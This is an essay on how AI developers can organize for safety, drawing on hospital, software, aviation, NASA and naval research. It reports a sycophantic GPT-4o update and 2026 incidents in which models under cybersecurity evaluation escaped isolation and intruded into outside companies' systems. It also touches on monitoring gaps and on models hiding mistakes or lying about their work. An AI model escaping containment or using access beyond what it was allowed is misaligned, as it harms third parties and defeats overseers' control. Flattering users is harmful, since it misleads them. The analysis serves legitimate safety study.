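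Managers still have to decide how detailed a safety procedure should be. Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005), in *Safety climate in health care organizations*, asked 632 people in 46 hospital units about their unit's safety climate, including how detailed they thought its safety procedures were, and compared the answers with the number of treatment errors. The relationship between perceived detail and errors was curved, so the change in errors that went with more detail depended on how detailed people already thought the procedures were.

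The abstract does not give the direction of the curve. Units with a moderate level of detail would have the fewest errors if the curve is U-shaped, but the most if it is an inverted U. The existence of a curve therefore does not show that a moderate amount of procedure is safest.

The more useful finding for AI developers may be that the curve varied with how much priority staff thought their unit gave to safety. Units with equally detailed procedures had different numbers of errors depending on this perception, so a developer that copies another's manual can't count on getting the same results.

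These numbers need caution because the study compared units, so its effective sample was closer to 46 than to 632. Like other climate surveys, it measured perceptions, in this case how detailed respondents thought the procedures were. Units that have had many errors may also write more procedures in response. Error counts also depend on people's willingness to report, so a unit that reports its errors openly can look worse than one that hides them. *Readiness to report medical treatment errors* (Naveh, Katz-Navon and Stern, 2006) found that safety climate may affect how departments use reporting systems. *Treatment Errors in Healthcare*, a study of 21 medical units, came closer to Adler and Borys's distinction by measuring whether staff found the safety procedures suitable for their daily work.

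Hospitals at least treat enough patients to make errors countable, whereas an AI developer may release only a handful of major models a year.

### Outside approval of software changes

Software engineering is much closer to AI developers' daily work. Many companies require someone outside a team, such as a senior manager or a change approval board, to approve each change to their software. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, DORA's 2019 report found that such approval made software delivery worse. The report found no evidence that a more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, roughly the share of changes that break something. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

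DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they go wrong. If managers respond by adding approvals, the batches grow again. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with support from automated tests. It would reserve the boards for coordinating teams and weighing speed against business risk. It also found that teams did better when their members clearly understood their existing approval process, as one would expect from Adler and Borys's concept of transparency.

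The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that the firms' review boards had approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered. Some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. sysdesign-wiki, which quotes these figures, concludes that a board with a 100 percent approval rate is not filtering out risk. Such a board may still reduce risk, because engineers who expect hard questions may fix or withdraw a bad change before the board considers it, but its record gives no evidence that it can refuse one.

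How far this applies to AI safety depends on what counts as a failure. DORA's surveys measure delivery and stability. If a company releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the software may be running perfectly, and the change fail rate would not reflect the harm. A colleague on the same team is well placed to spot a bug but has the same deadline as the author and may share the same assumptions about what the model can do. DORA's result is a good reason not to send every small code change to a committee, but it is much weaker evidence against outside review of a few decisions that could have very grave results.

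The finding is also getting old. In 2019, DORA reported that the best organizations were both fast and stable. Its latest edition, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey from June and July 2025, described AI as amplifying an organization's existing strengths and dysfunctions. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarized the 2025 research as showing that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reported that DORA is not running a survey in 2026. If AI writes more code than colleagues can read carefully, peer review may well be less effective now than it was in 2019.

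### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to its model GPT-4o through its review process and released it to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users: it flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it passed review.

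The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault.

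OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before deployment tracked it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

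OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, and it had no rule for how much weight to give the unease. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress. Because no rule required it to stop, OpenAI relied on the positive signals from users in the trial and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

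The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced changes to its rules:

- Problems of behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch. OpenAI committed itself to blocking on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when user trials look good.
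- Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
- Some updates may first go to users who volunteer to test them.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first change uses a formal rule to protect informal judgment, since testers no longer need quantitative evidence to be taken seriously. However, OpenAI did not specify how much unease is enough or who decides, so the rule could still fail under pressure.

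Hindsight can also make the testers' unease look like stronger evidence than it was. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence, and blocking an update every time would delay many harmless ones. If they rarely feel uneasy, ignoring them was a much worse mistake. And this is the company's own account of a failure it could reverse in a day, so we may not learn much from it about failures that can't be reversed.

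### Drifting while following the rules

OpenAI's process missed a hazard in a single launch. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) worry about a slower failure, in which a developer completes all its safety processes and still drifts toward disaster. Normalization of deviance, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, is the gradual acceptance of departures from safety norms because none has yet ended in disaster. It can happen without anyone being reckless, because an organization can keep giving its people reasons to believe they are being safe.

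Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms and argue that all of them are at work in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work seem like friction. People who urge caution have to prove their case, when it should be up to the others to prove that a release is safe.
- **False assurance from prior success.** Each model that a company deploys without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even if the next one is more capable.
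- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, so a warning may never reach anyone who can act on it. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Overseers come to rely on the organizations they oversee. AI developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, although outsiders rate them and some laws now require developers to have one.

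Because people drift while following the rules, Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone would stop the drift. They want safety staff to be independent of managers under pressure to release products, and they want separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

The *Challenger* analogy is strongest on the burden of proof. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, on earlier flights. NASA came to treat each safe return as confirmation that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then, they had to show that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. OpenAI's testers were in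 a similar position in 2025, when they had only an impression to set against favorable numbers.

The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety, though Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat it as evidence at all. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, after 24 successes. If a shuttle has a probability *p* of failing on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. That is about 38 percent if the risk per flight is 4 percent, and nearly 5 percent even if the risk is 12 percent. Twenty-four successes could therefore rule out a shuttle that fails half the time, but not one that is still too dangerous to fly. The calculation also assumes that every flight is alike, and the 25th launch was unusually cold. That assumption is even less justified for AI developers, since each new model is meant to do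 things that earlier ones could not.

But NASA had a norm to depart from, because the seals were not supposed to erode at all. With AI models, as Barkett and colleagues admit, people often can't tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior. They reply that this makes matters worse, because nobody can correct what they can't see. That may be true, but the problem is then a different one, because a developer that never set a standard has not normalized a departure from it. Writing a threshold down is then more useful than their doubts about rules suggest, since it gives people something to measure drift against.

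The Boeing 737 MAX shows how oversight can fail. Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus quickly and without making airlines pay for simulator training, so it modified an old design. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and it judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the certification work, and FAA managers overruled concerns from some of their own engineers. Faulty sensor data then led the software to force down two aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

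AI developers that test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough are certifying themselves in much the same way. In Boeing's case, though, the FAA had the legal power and decades of experience to certify aircraft properly, so it could in principle take back the work it had delegated, which was much of the total. AI oversight has had much less time to erode, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call it "embryonic". Before governments could take over the testing, they would have to build up the expertise, most of which is inside the developers.

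A more general problem is that the cases are all disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Many organizations have tight schedules and divided departments but never have a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered research that applied the concept, so it was very likely to find those dynamics.

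Barkett and colleagues concede several further limits. People usually recognize normalization only after the disaster. The AI field is more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not help much if the organizational structure stays the same. They also treat companies and states together, though companies and states have different incentives. Most importantly, the signs they point to, such as safety researchers leaving and companies revising their safety frameworks, are consistent with both drift and learning under difficult conditions.

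They propose that researchers distinguish learning from drift by coding every published revision of a developer's framework as stricter or looser and comparing the dates with other events. If the developer is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time. Researchers could then check the result against first-hand accounts from former employees. This is a good test, and the public revision histories are enough to begin it. The timing may be hard to interpret, though, because AI developers release models so often that almost any revision will come within a few weeks of a competitor's launch.

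## Central control and local judgement in hazardous work

No developer can write a rule for every hazard, so somebody has to decide what to do when no rule applies. There are good reasons to leave that decision to the people doing the work, but also to keep it with central management. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need local judgement and central control at once, and that no organization can provide both. If his argument holds for AI development, a developer can't make itself safe by finding the right point on Burns and Stalker's scale, because every point leaves one of the two needs unmet.

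### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It depends on two properties of a technology, which Marais (2005) defines and illustrates in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*.

*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The piece was an additional safety feature, so operators would be unlikely to suspect it as the cause. On an assembly line, interactions are *linear*. A badly fitted door causes trouble at the next station, as everyone would expect.

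*Tight coupling* means that parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly changes the others. If a valve sticks in a chemical plant, pressure may build up in the next vessel before anyone has read the alarm. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet the following week, and other departments aren't affected.

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling require different kinds of control. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem must be free to investigate and improvise, because nobody at headquarters can have foreseen it. In a tightly coupled system, they have no time to investigate, so they must immediately carry out a response that headquarters planned in advance.

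| Interactions | Coupling | Examples | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loose | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Either kind |
| Linear | Tight | Dams, rail transport | Central |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, research firms | Local |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, space missions | Both, which Perrow thought impossible |

Managers can't easily drill operators to obey without hesitation and also teach them to question what they are doing. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this theory to AI and describes a further difficulty. Decentralizing a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralizing it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling.

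An accident can be inevitable yet unlikely to happen during a system's lifetime. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. It will certainly have one if it runs forever, but the chance over thirty years of operation is about 0.3 percent. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who objected that inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the accident would take far longer to happen than the system will last.

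Marais also found Perrow too pessimistic. Perrow concentrated on *redundancy*, the use of backups that duplicate a part or a task, which does add complexity. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. They can also limit the damage from an accident without knowing what will cause it, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

### Authority on an aircraft carrier

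In the 1980s, a group of researchers began to study organizations that seemed to be doing what Perrow considered impossible. The researchers used the term "high reliability organizations" for those that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In an influential 1991 article, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini drew on aircraft carriers and air traffic control to argue that such organizations change their structure with the pace of the work. In routine periods, decisions follow rank. When the pressure rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise, then returns to the formal hierarchy once the pressure falls.

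According to this reply, one structure can't be central and local at the same moment, but an organization doesn't have to keep one structure all day. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, identify this as a main point of disagreement between the two schools.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied US Navy flight operations at sea. The ship often ran on formal orders and salutes, as they had expected, but flight operations were relatively flat and collegial. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flying immediately on seeing danger. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another,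 and a superior settled the matter by direct order only in the rare cases when they could not agree.

Rank still mattered, and Rochlin and colleagues thought it made the informal arrangements work. People knew where they stood and how they would be promoted, so they had less reason to hoard information or undermine one another. This gives reason to doubt that a flat organization chart will produce frank conversation. At a fast-growing AI company, where next year's jobs have not been settled, a researcher may have more to lose by helping a rival team than a naval officer does.

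Carrier crews also checked one another constantly. Almost everyone who helped land an aircraft took part in a continuous conversation over several channels, so someone would probably notice if anything was out of place. Some units normally worked below capacity and could take over the tasks of a unit that failed.

If people at the bottom can act without asking, something has to stop their actions from conflicting, and the psychologist Karl Weick argued that culture could do this. *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (first published in 1987) draws on air traffic control and NASA to argue that organizations need people and communication as complex as the technology they run. Part of his argument is that an organization can centralize the assumptions behind decisions and then decentralize the decisions. Two controllers who have learned to treat the same signs as dangerous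 will respond in much the same way without a supervisor telling them to.

Shared assumptions are a faster form of central control than orders and take less effort, but they are harder to inspect. If everyone at an AI developer has learned that a test environment is sealed, nobody will check it for leaks, and the uniformity that Weick valued will lead every shift to make the same mistake.

### A hierarchy made for rebuilding

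The carrier's flexibility was informal. The *incident command system*, which many American emergency services use to organize their response at the scene, makes some of that flexibility part of the formal structure. It has named roles, a chain of command and standard procedures, so it looks strongly mechanistic on Burns and Stalker's scale. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used it and concluded that this bureaucratic system produced remarkably flexible and reliable organizations.

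They found three main reasons. First, commanders could rapidly change the formal structure. The first officer to arrive took charge, added roles as the fire grew, moved people between roles and handed over command when someone more senior arrived. If the plan was failing, commanders could pull everyone back and start again. Second, firefighters could improvise within limits they all understood. Third, the department worked to keep everyone's understanding of the fire up to date, so that people who improvised could see how their actions fitted in with the rest.

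Because the rules specified how to change the organization, people could change it quickly without losing track of who was in charge. This is close to Adler and Borys's enabling bureaucracy, except that firefighters may have only seconds to decide. An AI developer could borrow the idea fairly easily, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Staff could practice who takes command when a model does something alarming, who may shut down its computers, who calls an affected outsider, and how command passes to the next shift.

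But the study covered a single department, whose members had trained together and knew how fires behave. For larger emergencies that involve many independent organizations, Groenendaal and colleagues describe a dispute between scholars who favor putting the organizations under a hierarchical chain of command and others who favor decentralized coordination. A model that gets into another company's computers creates this harder kind of emergency, because the developer can't give orders to the victim's staff.

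### Doubts about the successful cases

Barkett and colleagues looked only at disasters. The high reliability researchers had the opposite problem, because they looked only at successes, and organizations that had disasters may have shared the same features. A good safety record may also be due to luck. Scott Sagan's 1993 study of American nuclear forces, including their operations during the Cuban missile crisis, found dangerous near misses even though no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

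Researchers disagree even about how to define high reliability. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Marais objected that an organization with an opportunity to fail every second could pass this test while killing people every day. Comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period would be fairer.

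Marais's most damaging objection is that these organizations lacked Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. On this view, the successes support Perrow because the systems were simple and loosely coupled enough to control.

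Rochlin and colleagues would dispute part of this, since they described carriers as operating "under the most extreme conditions in the least stable environment" of any organization their group studied. Marais replied, in effect, that carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly seventy-five years, the greatest being the jet aircraft. Both can be accurate. The sea and the schedule may change by the minute while the hazards on deck stay much the same for decades, and it is the stability of the hazards that lets a nineteen-year-old recognize danger.

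Sailors also have less authority than admiring accounts suggest, since they may abort a landing but not order one. When a system always has a safe way to stop, letting anyone stop it wastes little more than some fuel. Marais warned that people who act alone can cause an accident where actions interact in complicated ways.

Safety can also conflict with an organization's other goals. In peacetime a carrier's main task is to launch and recover aircraft safely, so safety and the mission rarely conflict. In wartime they do, and Marais mentions the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner. Most companies exist for some purpose other than safety. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline.

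Backups have limits too, because they protect against independent faults but not against a mistake repeated in every one. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. An AI developer that has several models check one another could have this problem if training gave the models the same blind spot.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who supervised Marais's thesis, has long made a related point. In *Safety III* (2020), she argued that designers must build flexibility and resilience into the whole system and can't leave them to operators. She was criticizing a different school, but her argument also applies to companies that hope vigilant staff will compensate for bad design. Leveson and Marais share an approach, so they shouldn't be counted as independent critics.

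Haavik and colleagues judged that the debate between Perrow's supporters and the high reliability school ended in deadlock, and they cited Leveson's suggestion that the two sides were discussing different types of organization. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by considering how organizations change over time. In their account, an organization may be highly reliable at first, but its practice drifts away from written procedure, much as in the normalization of deviance. This drift does no visible harm until an emergency requires the organization's parts to act together again and they can't. The account is plausible, but it can explain almost any outcome, because its supporters can say after an accident that the organization had stopped being highly reliable.

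### What AI developers would have to copy

High reliability organizations had advantages that AI developers may lack, most importantly knowledge of their technology. La Porte and Consolini described people who worked with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their operations. AI developers can't predict everything a new model will do and often learn what it can do by testing it. In this respect they are closer to the space shuttle program. Marais notes that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, compared with a total of just over 4,000 components in its most critical category.

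The task is also less stable. A carrier crew will land aircraft next year in roughly the way it does now, but a team that tests chatbots this year may spend next year testing groups of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some parts of the job change more slowly. Cutting off a model's internet access, preserving the records and calling the affected company will be much the same for the next model, so a developer can drill people in those tasks even if it can't predict what will go wrong.

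Hazardous work doesn't always require long training. Electrical utilities and air traffic control rely on it, but Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy performed very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew, even while replacing half its officers every year. An AI developer with high staff turnover could therefore still be reliable. However, the Navy kept experienced chief petty officers who could teach newcomers an established job, and AI developers have few people who could fill that role.

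The largest developers can probably afford high reliability, but money helps only if it pays for slack, such as testers with an unscheduled afternoon or a security team that is not already working at full capacity. A company can spend billions on computers and still have nobody free to investigate an odd alert on a Saturday.

High reliability organizations also try to learn from simulations, stories and near misses rather than from errors, because a single error may be disastrous. AI developers learn mostly by training a model, seeing what it does wrong and trying again, and safety testers deliberately provoke failures to study them. This is sensible as long as the failures are confined to the test.

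### When tests reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well its models can attack computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

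OpenAI was responsible for the test environment, the models and the monitoring. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity, Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and the two then got in touch. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to July 11. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16 without naming who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21.

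OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July 11, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which makes the timeline look worse. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. As with the testers' unease about GPT-4o, how bad a lapse this was depends partly on how many similar signals came to nothing. But a carrier crew would not have needed certainty to stop flying, check the deck and resume, and nobody would have been punished for a false alarm.

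OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, OpenAI told Fortune in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident. Their report runs to 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. That period included many of the key events but excluded the earlier weeks, which matter for understanding why people who had seen signs of trouble did not stop the tests.

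Anthropic ran its tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and a misconfiguration left internet access open in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, according to Moyo (2026) in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. Three Claude models got into the live systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations noticed at the time. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one of the models had scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

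Anthropic discovered the intrusions because a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI prompted it to look. It began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after the disclosure, and published its findings a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months, but finding and reporting it took only a week, so the company could presumably have done the same review in May.

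PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need 23,500 hours to read them all, or about thirteen years of full-time work. Spot checks would not have helped much, because if each incident took up a single run, a random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 3 percent chance of including any of the three incidents.

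Those numbers also show why Roberts's test of reliability is too easy to pass. If every run counts as an opportunity for disaster, Anthropic avoided disaster more than 140,000 times and would qualify as a high reliability organization, even though its models had broken into three other organizations without its knowledge.

Other developers had similar incidents. Axios reported that Meta had disclosed one, and The Indian Express (September 2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, reported that Google's models had entered the systems of three companies. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case in September. With four developers involved, the problem is hard to attribute to one company's culture. The developers may have copied one another's methods or faced the same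 pressures, or the models may have improved faster than the arrangements for containing them.

### Loosening the coupling

The tests had both of Perrow's properties. Models, shared computers and outside partners affected one another in ways nobody had planned, and an agent can act much faster than a person can read what it is doing. But the incidents don't fully fit Perrow's dilemma, in which operators see trouble but lack either the freedom or the instructions to deal with it. In Anthropic's case nobody saw any trouble, so it made no difference who had the authority to respond.

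Sailors on the carrier can use their authority to stop operations because they are on the deck. The main obstacle to copying this arrangement is that an AI developer may have no employee watching a test, in which case giving every employee the right to halt it decentralizes very little. Automated monitors can cover far more than people can, but someone must decide which alerts stop a run immediately and which wait for a person. That decision is made centrally but governs local action, much like the shared assumptions that Weick described.

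OpenAI's changes mostly increased central control. Its August technical report (OpenAI, 2026) lists better monitoring and alerting, and a more centralized incident response process. Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened its security protocols and made organizational changes, according to a machine-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A central response team makes sense when a single incident affects a research group, a security team and another company, since none of them can see all of it. But it would be a poor substitute for local authority if a researcher had to wait for the team's permission to shut down a test.

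Air traffic control suggests a way to rely less on both central control and local judgement. Its designers kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers or headquarters could be a little slow without anyone dying, so safety did not depend on either being brilliant. A developer can likewise run its most dangerous tests on computers with no connection to the outside world, keep those computers separate from the ones its other teams share, and run only as many tests at once as it can monitor. These precautions take time and money, and they will make some tests less realistic.

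The developer could then treat starting and stopping differently, as the Navy does. Before a test starts, one named person at the developer, not at its partner, would have to confirm that the environment is isolated. Once the test is running, anyone who sees something odd could stop it without asking. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time and annoys a colleague, but mistakenly stopping a product launch is much more expensive, and far fewer companies would let a junior employee do it.

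## Where the authority to stop a release sits

Because stopping a launch is expensive, most companies leave the decision to a few senior people. Often the same people are responsible for shipping the product, so it matters whom the safety staff report to. A safety function is independent to the degree that the people who judge safety are free of the managers responsible for shipping products. Independence is easy to confuse with decentralization, which is the degree to which people close to the work make the decisions.

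Suppose two AI developers each employ forty safety testers. One centralizes them in a single department, but they are not independent, because the head of research runs the department, sets their pay and can overrule them. The other spreads its testers across the product teams but keeps them independent by letting each of them block a team's release and allowing only the board to lift the block.

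Independence also depends on things that an organization chart leaves out, such as who can dismiss the testers, who decides which results they see and who provides their budget. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* recommended that NASA give authority over technical requirements, and over waivers from them, to an engineering body with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Headquarters would fund this body directly, so that a program seeking a waiver would not be funding the engineers who decided whether to grant it. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the budget is probably computing time, since testers need the same chips that researchers want for training.

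But people who lose nothing from a delay may block harmless releases, and people who work apart from researchers understand less about what the researchers are building.

### Three ways to place safety staff

A developer can put its safety staff in a separate unit, embed them in research teams, or divide the work among what risk managers call the *three lines of defense*.

| Design | What the staff see | What they can stop | How it fails |
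|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety unit | All the company's models, but often late | A release, if the unit has a veto | Research teams withhold information, or executives overrule the unit |
| Embedded safety staff | One team's daily work, including failed experiments | Bad design choices, mostly by persuasion | Staff adopt the team's deadlines, and nobody adds up the risks across teams |
| Three lines of defense | The work itself, the risks across teams, and whether the checks work | A release, if the risk managers have a veto; auditors normally only report | Each line relies on the others, and auditors check paperwork |

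A separate unit can compare models across the company, and its members can stop a release without disappointing the people they work with every day. However, by the time they receive a model, the sales department may have told customers when to expect it. Working in a separate unit also does not guarantee that they will have the courage to stop a release. When a stress test gave alarming results at Silicon Valley Bank, its separate risk department changed the test's assumptions.

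An embedded safety researcher might notice during training that a reward encourages the model to hide its mistakes, and persuade a teammate to change it that afternoon. No committee could act so quickly. But the researcher's pay and friendships depend on the team finishing on time. And if six teams each have one such researcher, each may accept a small risk, even though the combined risk would look unacceptable to someone who saw all six.

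In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, suggested how AI companies could use the three lines. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create a risk and manage it day to day. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, whose employees check whether the other arrangements work. They report directly to the board of directors, which makes them independent of senior management.

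Suppose a research team finds that a new model sometimes lies about its work. The risk specialists decide whether the rate is above the company's limit, and may object to the release. The internal auditors, who don't retest the model, might check whether the last ten releases had the required tests, whether anyone changed a limit after seeing a score, and whether objections reached the board. This review is too slow to stop tomorrow's launch, but it is good for finding gradual drift, which people working on a single launch can't easily see.

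Schuett's case for the model rests largely on its use in other industries, but its record in banking is mixed. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had apparently promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis. Risk managers, compliance officers and auditors lacked the status to challenge the staff who made the money. An AI developer that copied the model without giving its risk specialists any standing among researchers could expect the same result.

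### OpenAI's reorganizations

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff several times since 2024, and not all of the teams involved could stop a release. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

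OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a separate unit can still depend on others for what it needs. But the team did long-term research and was not responsible for approving releases. When OpenAI dissolved it, the company lost a source of knowledge about future hazards but did not lose a veto over releases.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Below the board, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, assigned the review of test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. In the April 2025 version, this group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided. Neither the tester nor the advisory group could therefore veto a release, and the board committee could intervene only if it learned of the problem in time.

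*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put safety and research under one leader in July 2026. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

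A reasonable argument for the merger is that much safety work involves changing how a model learns, so the people doing it need to work with the people training the model. A shared manager can settle a technical dispute in one conversation. Lawrence and Lorsch, who found that departments with different ways of working need strong coordination, might have approved of the aim. But the integrators they described linked departments that kept their own goals. When one executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, that executive may settle a conflict between the two without the board ever hearing of it.

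News of the merger came out on July 10, a day before the date that the AI Incident Database gives for the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, so the merger can't have caused those lapses. They happened while safety systems still had its own head outside the new structure, which suggests that the earlier arrangement had serious gaps too.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial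 Times did not withdraw its report.

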